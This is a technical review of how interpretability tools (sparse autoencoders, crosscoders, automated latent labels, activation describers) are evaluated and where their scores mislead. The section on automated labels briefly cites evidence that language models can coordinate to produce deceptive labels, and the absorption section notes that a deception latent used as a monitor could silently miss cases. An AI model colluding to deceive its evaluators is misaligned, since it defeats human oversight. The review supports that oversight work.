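Researchers can create ground truth by building the activations themselves. They choose a set of feature directions, add up a few at a time to make artificial activations, train an SAE on these, and check whether its latents point along the chosen directions.

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions fᵢ of length one in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation is

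x = Σᵢ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

where bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 if it isn't, and cᵢ is a random positive strength. About 20 features are active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so they had the right size and sparsity from the start. Many earlier synthetic tests used only about twice as many features as dimensions, which makes the problem much easier.

To score the result, they find the latent direction wⱼ closest to each feature:

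recovery(fᵢ) = maxⱼ (fᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖fᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

The score is a cosine, so a perfect match scores 1. A useless dictionary still scores above zero, because the closest of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.35. A cosine above 0.8 is far higher than chance would produce.

The tests covered four sparse autoencoder designs. TopK keeps the k most active latents for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, in which the first latents must reconstruct the activation on their own before later ones add detail.

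In the simpler experiment, all features were equally frequent. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

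An SAE with three correct directions can still explain two thirds of the variance because many wrong combinations of directions come fairly close to an activation. Each activation has only 100 entries, and the SAE can use about 20 of its 3,200 directions to fit them.

In the more realistic experiment, the most frequent features were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Matryoshka found a few more moderately frequent features but missed some of the most frequent ones.

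Frequent features have an advantage because a missing feature causes error only when it is active. In this experiment all features have similar strengths, so each one's share of the variance is roughly proportional to its frequency. The frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten, and the most frequent fraction q of the features therefore accounts for about

1 − 10^(−4.3q)

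of the variance. The top 8% of features account for 55%, and the top 43% for nearly 99%. The rarer half accounts for less than 1%, so an SAE could miss all of it with hardly any effect on its explained variance. Someone looking for a rare behaviour would get no warning from the score.

No feature had a frequency advantage in the simpler experiment, so frequency can't explain the failures there. Training stopped at wrong dictionaries because they fitted the data well enough.

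### Adding hierarchy and correlation

Features in these experiments are independent of each other, which is unlikely in a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, February 2026) provides a larger standard dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a feature such as "dog" can be active only when its parent "animal" is active, and siblings such as "dog" and "bird" are never active together. The dataset also contains random correlations between features, and an average of 34 features are active at once.

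The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they think SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features. An SAE this small cannot recover every feature, and training encourages it to mix several features in one latent.

The benchmark has two main ground-truth scores. For the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), an algorithm pairs latents with features one to one, so as to make the total similarity as high as possible. The score is the average over the m matched pairs:

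MCC = (1/m) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

where wⱼ and dᵢ are the directions of a latent and its matched feature, both of length one. The pairing prevents one latent from getting credit for several features, which the recovery formula above allows.

MCC measures whether the directions are right. F1 measures whether the latents are active at the right times. For each latent and its best-matching feature, precision P is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall R is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. Then

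F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a latent is active on only half of a feature's occurrences and nowhere else, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.67.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance but did poorly on MCC and F1, the two ground-truth scores. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time. They find the latent that best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat with what remains.

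To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more, and each active feature looks slightly like many inactive ones. Explained variance fell for every design except Matching Pursuit, where it rose while MCC and F1 fell. Its step-by-step search used chance overlaps between directions to fit the activations more closely, without learning the underlying features. On a language model, researchers would have seen only the improvement in reconstruction.

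The best sparse autoencoder design, Matryoshka, reached a peak F1 of about 0.88, while ordinary supervised probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes were trained with labels, so the comparison mainly shows that the information was present in the activations and easy to extract. Raising the autoencoders' L0 increased recall but lowered precision.

Language models show a similar gap. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE-based probes under scarce data, unbalanced classes, noisy labels and distribution shift, where ready-made concepts ought to help most. The SAE probes beat standard methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results.

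### How far synthetic data resembles a language model

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower bound. It tests SAEs under the conditions they were designed for, where every feature is a direction and only a few features are active at a time. A design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real network.

This is a reasonable presumption, but a real network could still be easier in other respects. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but nobody knows whether Gemma has close to that many. They also had to guess the strength of the correlations and the depth of the hierarchy, and they warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. Some features may not be single directions.

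The main evidence for a resemblance is that the benchmark reproduces several patterns from language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs perform well despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit shows the opposite pattern, and supervised probes have an advantage. Matryoshka's lead also held under most changes to the synthetic data. One exception was when features varied more in strength, and the basic SAE design had the best MCC.

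Rankings can change even when the data stay the same. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench with the settings from their own experiment. At k = 20, TopK had an explained variance of 0.897 and an average cosine of 0.644 between true and learned features. BatchTopK had 0.799 and 0.322. Matryoshka came last with 0.773 and 0.309, although it had been the best design in the original benchmark. The original didn't include TopK, and the training settings and exact recovery score differed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they make it risky to choose a design from one table of synthetic results.

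Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's success on simple data carries over to language models. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with random parts scored about as close to trained TopK SAEs as to trained SAEs of other designs, and the researchers conclude that TopK's high recovery was an artefact of the simple data. That conclusion relies on the same language-model scores that they consider unable to detect real features. TopK may recover more features in Gemma too, even if these scores don't reflect it.

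### An audit of the standard benchmark

Most comparisons of SAEs on language models use the SAEBench suite. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs with it and found that better reconstruction didn't reliably lead to better results on other tasks. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight scores.

Two of these scores, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), were new. SCR starts with a probe for profession, trained on data in which profession and gender always coincide. Researchers delete the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the probe's lost accuracy on balanced data this restores. TPP uses separate probes for several professions. Researchers delete the latents that matter most to one probe, and the score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for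 the others.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited six SAEBench scores, including SCR and TPP. Chanin also co-authored SAEBench.

The simplest test was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of those five scores, two single runs must differ by about 3.93s to be significantly different at the 5% level. For a sparse probe on one latent, this threshold was 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues found a smaller gap, 0.03, between trained SAEs and random baselines, although they averaged over three trained SAEs and the threshold is for single runs. When sparse probing used 113 datasets instead of 5, the threshold was only 0.004. For TPP at its standard setting, which deletes ten latents, the threshold was about 0.039, larger than the average score of 0.025.

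Chanin then scored four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, repeatedly as each trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction and sparse probing improved, but SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test deleted 50 or more latents. At the standard setting of ten latents, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Taken at face value, the drops in SCR and TPP would be a reason to stop training early.

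A falling score could be correct, since longer training might make the latents worse even as reconstruction improves. The audit's comparison with known features is therefore important for interpreting the decline.

Ghosh and colleagues found that TPP hardly changed between 5 million and 500 million tokens and took this as a sign that separating classes needs relatively little data. But the results above show that TPP is very noisy and can even decline with training, so it may be unable to detect any effect of the extra data.

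In a harder comparison, Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, each with three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores differed between variants by clearly more than chance, and four of those seven were reconstruction scores. On nine others, including SCR, TPP and sparse probing at some common settings, the best variant was different for each seed.

Pure noise would produce much the same result. If the four variants were equally good, three seeds would produce three different winners 37.5% of the time (¾ × ½), so about 10 of the remaining 27 scores should show this pattern by chance. The variants may also be nearly equal in quality, in which case a good score should not separate them. But a researcher who trained each variant only once would still have seen a winner on every score.

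The last test used SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, built artificial versions of the tasks, and calculated the rank correlation between each score and the SAEs' MCC. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.76, depending on the number of latents, for sparse probing on single features that the SAE was large enough to cover. It was −0.03 for TPP at its standard setting.

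For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 when the test deleted 10 latents, −0.15 when it deleted 100 and −0.64 when it deleted 500. Even with 10 deleted, an SAE given the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When Chanin changed the statistics of the synthetic data, the correlation at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each of these correlations comes from only five trained SAEs.

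Sparse probing scores can't distinguish a good dictionary from a mediocre one when the task is too easy. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also took a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder, so each latent was active at the same times as before but had another latent's direction. The table shows the scores before and after the shuffle. The smallest reliable differences come from the repeated runs on a larger SAE for the same layer.

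| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Original SAE | Shuffled directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.012 | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.016 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| Causal editing | 0.004 | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.031 | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.039 | 0.046 | 0.004 |

Scores for sparse probing and automated descriptions changed by no more than the noise between repeated runs, because both depend only on when latents are active. A researcher who wants to claim that a latent's direction has a meaning, for instance to steer the network with it, needs other evidence. SCR and TPP did register the damage, so they can apparently detect a completely broken SAE, even though they rank working SAEs badly.

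Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP and improve the other scores, mainly by adding datasets. SCR and TPP were among the scores on which Matryoshka did best in SAEBench, so the case for Matryoshka is now weaker, though its results on sparse probing and causal editing still support it.

The audit's training experiments used only one language model, and the four SAEs with the long training runs had only one seed each. The audit did not test automated descriptions or causal editing against ground truth, because they need real text and a real network. For the other scores, the ground truth came from a synthetic dataset that Chanin helped design.

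### Feature absorption

Some errors follow from the training objective. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and an ordinary probe detected the S in the model's activations.

Another latent, for the word "short", was active instead and had absorbed the more general "starts with S" feature. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction. This is about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Deleting the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. When Chanin and colleagues first removed its "starts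 with S" component, deleting the rest had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty can reward an SAE for merging two features into one latent. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for everything else about "short", both of length one and at right angles. The activation for "short" contains s + t. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs an activity of 1 on both, for a total of 2. An SAE with a merged latent in the direction (s + t)/√2 needs an activity of only √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct s + t perfectly, but the merged version has a lower penalty and a lower L0. Training therefore favors the merged version, and a researcher who looked only at reconstruction and sparsity would choose it too.

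Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four synthetic features and four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with a second, more general feature, the latent for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present. The other two features were unaffected.

Absorption is easy to miss when a latent's label comes from the texts that activate it most. For a latent labeled "starts with S", those texts would all contain words that start with S, so the label would look correct, and the S words that fail to activate the latent wouldn't appear among them. A latent that seemed to represent deception could likewise fail to activate on one kind of deception, and someone using it as a monitor would get no warning.

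First letters are a good test case because anyone can check them. To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues find the main latents for a letter, then collect words where none of them activates but a probe still identifies the letter correctly. They delete latents one at a time to measure how much each affects the model's spelling. If one latent has a far larger effect than any other and its direction partly matches the probe's, they count the word as a case of absorption. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right.

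Every language-model SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, because the count leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent is only weakened. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later position, so deleting latents at the word itself has little effect.

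Changing an SAE's size or sparsity doesn't eliminate absorption, and more training data doesn't reliably reduce it. Ghosh and colleagues often found less absorption with small amounts of data than with 500 million tokens. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on absorption in SAEBench.

### Features that look unique to one model

The sparsity penalty can also distort comparisons between models. A crosscoder is an SAE variant that learns one dictionary for two models, such as a base model and the chat model trained from it. Each latent has a single activity but two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activations. If a latent's direction for the base model has zero length, the latent appears to represent a concept that chat training introduced.

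In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It produced 3,176 latents that seemed specific to the chat model, but most of them were not.

The original crosscoder has a penalty of

λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖)

where dⱼ,base and dⱼ,chat are the latent's two directions. Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which this can make a shared concept look unique.

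They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose that reconstructing a concept accurately in the base model requires a direction of length a. With length b instead, the squared error is f²(a − b)² and the penalty is λfb. Their sum is smallest at

b = a − λ/(2f)

or at zero if this is negative. If the concept is present but weak in the base model, the crosscoder therefore removes it from that model's side completely.

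The other is latent decoupling. The crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one latent that has a direction in both models, or with two separate latents, one for each model. The penalty is the same either way because the lengths of the directions add up to the same total. With two latents, the shared concept looks like two concepts, one that chat training removed and one that it added. Minder and colleagues found such pairs pointing in exactly the same direction.

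To detect these errors, they take each latent's direction in the chat model and calculate how much of it fits the base model's activations:

βⱼ,base = the β that minimises Σₓ ‖β fⱼ(x) dⱼ,chat − h_base(x)‖²

where h_base(x) is the base model's activation on text x. They do the same for the chat model and divide the two results. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. To find the cause of an error, they repeat the calculation with only the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructs, and again with only the part that it misses. A shrunken concept shows up in the missed part and a decoupled one in the reconstructed part.

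Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents and does not penalise the lengths of the directions. This removes the pressure towards zero, and splitting a concept across two latents now uses up two of the limited active slots instead of one. Most of the latents that this crosscoder marked as chat-only passed the check, including latents for false statements by the user and for several kinds of request that the model refuses.

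A behavioural experiment supports the correction. The researchers added latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to those of the intact chat model. When they added all latents, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, so the two would have looked equally good on an overall score.

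The difference appeared when the 3,176 most chat-specific latents were ranked by the lengths of their directions. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. With the original penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. Ranking those same latents by the new ratios identified the influential ones, with results close to BatchTopK's early in the reply. The original crosscoder had captured much of the same information but labelled it wrongly.

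These experiments covered the middle layers of small models. Over full replies, the crosscoders' reconstruction error contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the reconstruction did. Even a latent that passes every check may not represent a new concept, because a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an existing one that the chat model uses in different situations.

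## Labels and written explanations that sound right

Minder and colleagues could report a latent for false statements by the user only because someone had read the texts that activate it and named it. An SAE or crosscoder produces only numbers, not labels. Dictionaries typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, too many for people to label by hand, so language models now write most of the labels and grade them.

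### How a latent or neuron gets its label

The procedure that Heap and colleagues used for latents also works for neurons, the network's own hidden units. A language model (the explainer) describes the passages that most activate a latent or neuron. A scorer, which may be the same model, then uses only that description to predict which new passages or tokens will activate the latent or neuron. The score measures how often those predictions are right.

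*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses three such scores, and guessing gets 0.5 on each. For the detection score, the scorer sorts whole passages into activating and non-activating ones. For the fuzz score, it sees only activating passages and judges whether the marked tokens are the active ones. The embedding score is the AUROC of the similarity between vector embeddings of the description and the passages, so it needs no scorer. A description that captures the topic but not the particular words can do well on detection and badly on fuzz.

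Explanations based only on the passages that activate a latent most strongly can mislead, because those passages may show only part of what the latent responds to. Kim and colleagues therefore divide the activations into four bands by strength and take five passages from each. *Explainer—AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* describes an early case where GPT-4's explanations were good enough to distinguish highly activating passages from random ones, but did not explain how activity varied within a passage.

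Scoring against random passages also rewards labels that are much too broad. Suppose a latent is active only on passages about integrals, but its label is "mathematics". If 1% of ordinary text is about mathematics, a scorer using this label gets all 50 activating passages right and, on average, 49.5 of 50 random ones, for an accuracy of 99.5%. But in 10,000 ordinary passages, the label predicts activity on 100. If only five of those are about integrals, the label is wrong about the other 95. Testing the label on passages about algebra would expose the error.

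Kim and colleagues call the use of language models to both write and evaluate explanations a self-referential loop. It is not completely circular, because researchers compare the scorer's predictions with recorded activations, but similar models can miss the same patterns. If both the explainer and the scorer miss that all the active words begin with the same prefix, the score will be low and the researcher may attribute this to the latent. Kim and colleagues also cite evidence that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels. They use Llama 3.1 70B as both an explainer and the scorer, arguing that a classification task leaves less room for favouritism than an open-ended rating. Heap and colleagues showed with random transformers that a high score does not require a trained network.

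### One neuron with three meanings

A label can also fit every passage a researcher checks but fail on other text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through BERT and kept one 768-entry vector per sentence from the final layer, treating each entry as a neuron. The sentences came from four collections: questions posted on Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, random Wikipedia sentences, and novels.

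The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. The top sentences from the question-answering passages began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, people took documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. A researcher with only one of these collections would probably have settled on a label and seen no reason to doubt it.

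To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons (80%), 27 of 33 for random directions (82%), and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences (14%). Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Annotators rarely found patterns in random sentences, so they were not just finding patterns in any set of sentences they were given. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. The samples were small (five to eight neuron sets per collection), but the gap between 80% and 14% is too large to be chance.

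Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be close together and have something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, and a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The furthest sentences in one collection therefore come from a different region than those in another.

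Word counts support this explanation. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction for 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs tested. Only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and the question-answering passages. If trends in the two collections were unrelated, the figure would be about 6% (27.0% × 22.7%).

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses a weaker check for neurons that predict a specific next token. It takes each neuron's top examples from a collection of texts from different sources and counts how many sources they come from. Every neuron had at least two. This check catches a neuron whose examples all come from one source, but labelling the neuron separately on each source and comparing the labels would be a stricter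 test.

### Telling a bad latent from a bad description

A low score can mean that the latent responds to nothing coherent or that the explainer missed what it responds to. The remedies differ, since a researcher would retrain the SAE in one case and rewrite the description in the other. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interface in which experts sort latents into five categories:

| Category | What the expert finds | Likely source of the failure |
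|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | The SAE |
| Noisy activation | The activating passages have no common pattern | The SAE |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a surface pattern, such as a prefix | The explainer |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit a common topic, domain or tone | The explainer |
| Well-explained | The descriptions match the passages | None |

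The expert begins with pairs of latents that have similar directions, because splitting can't be seen by examining one latent at a time. One latent in the study was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own latent. Both latents' descriptions were accurate, and the fault appeared only when an expert read them side by side.

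For each remaining latent, the expert looks for a pattern in the passages and then compares it with descriptions from three different explainers. Software groups similar phrases from these descriptions into clusters and calculates their agreement as

S = (1/N) Σₖ Wₖ (nₖ − 1)/(N − 1)

where N is the number of explainers, nₖ is the number that contributed to cluster k, and Wₖ is the cluster's weight. Each explainer has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. If all three give a single phrase with the same meaning, S is 1. If two agree and the third differs, S is 1/3.

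When the descriptions seem wrong, the expert looks for a pattern in the passages. A visible pattern that every description misses suggests that the explainers failed. If there is no visible pattern and the descriptions disagree, the expert attributes the problem to the latent.

Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours making between 138 and 168 judgements by hand about the latents of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. A classifier trained on these judgements labelled the rest of the 16,384 latents. In the results, 45% to 51% of latents were well-explained and 43% to 46% were noisy, so the researchers attributed most failures to the SAE.

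Kim and colleagues then compared the results with a reference set of 233 latents. Rules based only on the automatic scores identified 10% of the noisy latents and classed 58% of them as well-explained. The experts identified 67% to 87% of them. But across all five categories, each expert's results were barely better than those of the rules, with an average F1 of 0.37 to 0.41 against 0.36. The judgements made by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The classifier labelled nearly all of the 16,384 latents, so the percentages for the whole SAE are rough estimates. Kim and colleagues consider them good enough to identify the main source of failure, but not to diagnose individual latents.

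The reference set isn't independent ground truth either. One author decided the labels after reading a language model's reasons for its own choices, so the circularity that DECODE was meant to remove partly remains.

The label "noisy activation" also depends on someone failing to see a pattern in a small number of passages. One expert rejected the description "missing" for a latent after finding few matches, then accepted it after noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues suspect anchoring, because this expert read the descriptions before the passages and reversed two other judgements in the same way. But the expert may have just overlooked the pattern at first.

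### Models that describe activations in sentences

Activation oracles and similar tools describe an activation directly, without collecting passages first. A language model writes the description, and it could produce a correct answer from its own broad knowledge without getting any information about the network under study. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They define privileged information as information that a user can get from the network's internal states but not by prompting it.

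They studied two methods. Patchscopes inserts one activation from the target model into a prompt for the describing model, which isn't trained for the task. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) inserts the activations for all tokens and trains the describing model to answer questions about them, which makes it a kind of activation oracle. In the main experiments, the target and describing models started as copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model.

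The first test used six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, from earlier evaluations of these methods. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave the untuned model the original text and the question, with no activations. On Llama 3.1, this baseline had an average accuracy of 0.64, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral, the baseline averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. High accuracy on these questions is therefore no evidence that a method has access to information available only from the activations.

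A model that describes activations doesn't see the original text, but it may be able to reconstruct it. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from the activations of one layer. They then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions using only the reconstructed text. It averaged 0.64 again, although it did worse than LIT on two of the six sets. LIT could therefore have reached its score by reconstructing the text and answering from its own knowledge.

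To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as favourite foods and sports, and trained only the target on their biographies. When the attributes followed stereotypes associated with the names, LIT identified the country of origin 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes between people, accuracy fell to 3%. The describing model was then given activations from the target trained on shuffled facts, and it was better at naming the original stereotyped attributes than the ones the target had learned. When both the names and the attributes were invented, both methods scored zero on all six attributes.

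They also trained the describing model on invented facts about a larger set of people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The averages over the six attributes were as follows.

| Which model had learned the invented facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target only (smaller set of people) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Describing model only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

In the last row, the scores were about as high as when the target had learned the facts, although it had never encountered these people. A faithful description of the target would have scored about zero. A user would have received fluent reports of knowledge that the target lacked.

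The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target had learned the invented facts, but those facts may not have been readable from the layers the methods used. A simple probe on the target's activations reached only 0.18 to 0.38 on the larger set, where guessing among ten answers gives 0.10. Because this positive control is so weak, the methods' failure may be partly due to the activations. The results also cover only 8-billion-parameter models and methods from 2024, so newer describers might do better. But the control with a target that lacks the relevant knowledge is simple to repeat on them, and it complements Karvonen and colleagues' finding that activation readers did not help predict behaviour.

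### Attention maps and property inference

Two older methods for explaining language models raise the same question of where an apparently meaningful result comes from. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues set out to study how language models represent abstraction, for instance that a Labradoodle is a dog. Both of their methods failed, and they published a post-mortem, *LLMs Explain't*, in January 2026.

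The first method is to read attention weights, which determine how much each token's position draws on the others. If a head in a late layer gives the position of "Labradoodle" a high weight on "dog", a researcher might conclude that the head tracks the relation between the two words. This assumes that the vector at each position still represents the word that entered there. Abdelhalim and colleagues found that by the middle layers these vectors were much less similar to the original word vectors and had become mixtures of several positions. When they shuffled the word vectors, swapped positions or added noise, the attention maps still looked linguistically structured. They don't measure how structured the maps looked, so this second finding rests on visual judgement.

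The other method, property inference, trains a simple model to predict human ratings or lists of a word's properties from its vector. High accuracy supposedly shows that the vector contains those properties. Abdelhalim and colleagues compared predictions of real properties with predictions of shuffled ones, which kept only the sparsity and range of the originals. They also estimated the highest score the method could reach by using the properties to predict themselves.

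| Property dataset | Real properties | Highest possible | Shuffled properties | Highest possible when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (F1) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Buchanan (F1) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Binder (rank correlation) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

In the paper's table, shuffling removed between 59% and 67% of each score, so meaningful properties are clearly easier to predict than shuffled ones, although the text describes the two sets of scores as nearly the same. The results still show that a correlation of 0.30 can arise without any meaning, and that an F1 of 0.25, which looks poor, is close to the limit for that dataset.

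A more specific test replaced each concept's true categories with random ones, so that a dog might no longer be an animal. The McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. The small drop is unsurprising because categories make up only part of the property lists, but it means the overall score can't support a claim about abstraction, the intended subject of the study.

### Were the tangled neurons misread?

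Researchers can also make the opposite error of reporting a tool's failure to find a pattern as a fact about the network. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argues that this happened with neurons. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they seem to have several unrelated meanings.

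The leading explanation for why a single neuron takes part in many unrelated features is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in nearly perpendicular directions. Researchers then need something like an SAE to untangle the features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other possible explanations, including features at exact right angles that don't line up with individual neurons.

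Cammarata helped find the evidence that first made superposition persuasive, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata now calls that interpretation a mistake because no later part of the network recovers the car feature from those neurons. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in pictures of both cats and cars.

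The essay's main experiment is on InceptionV1's last layer, where early researchers could interpret almost no neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and data the same, and now finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not cause the earlier difficulty. It doesn't show that anyone misread the original layer, which may really have been hard to interpret. To support the claim that it was misread, Cammarata relies on retraining the original architecture and following its least legible neurons, which seemed to expand to cover neighbouring topics. Cammarata describes a similar expansion in language models, where a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

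For language models, the reported change is even larger. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and the median neuron in a small Anthropic model scored 0 out of 14. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. This count treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The models, tools and standards differ, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much better the tools have become. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

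In some cases, the tool is at fault. One neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions, but these often turned out to be predictions that "boat" would come next. The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a similar case in Llama 3.1. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promoted the output "John". The automated label described when the neuron was active but didn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

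The risk with this approach is that someone who looks hard enough can connect almost anything. "Do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", and only the neuron's history during training makes the link convincing. Testing whether a label predicts something new is therefore more informative than relying on a reader's sense that the examples belong together. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran several such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using descriptions that AI agents wrote after experimenting on the neurons.

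A judge model given only a neuron's description predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy, but the inactive passages were random text, the same easy comparison as in the integrals example. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that was repairable in their setup. The judge could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that the descriptions capture a real trigger, but the neurons may have others. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and their results are strongest for strong activations.

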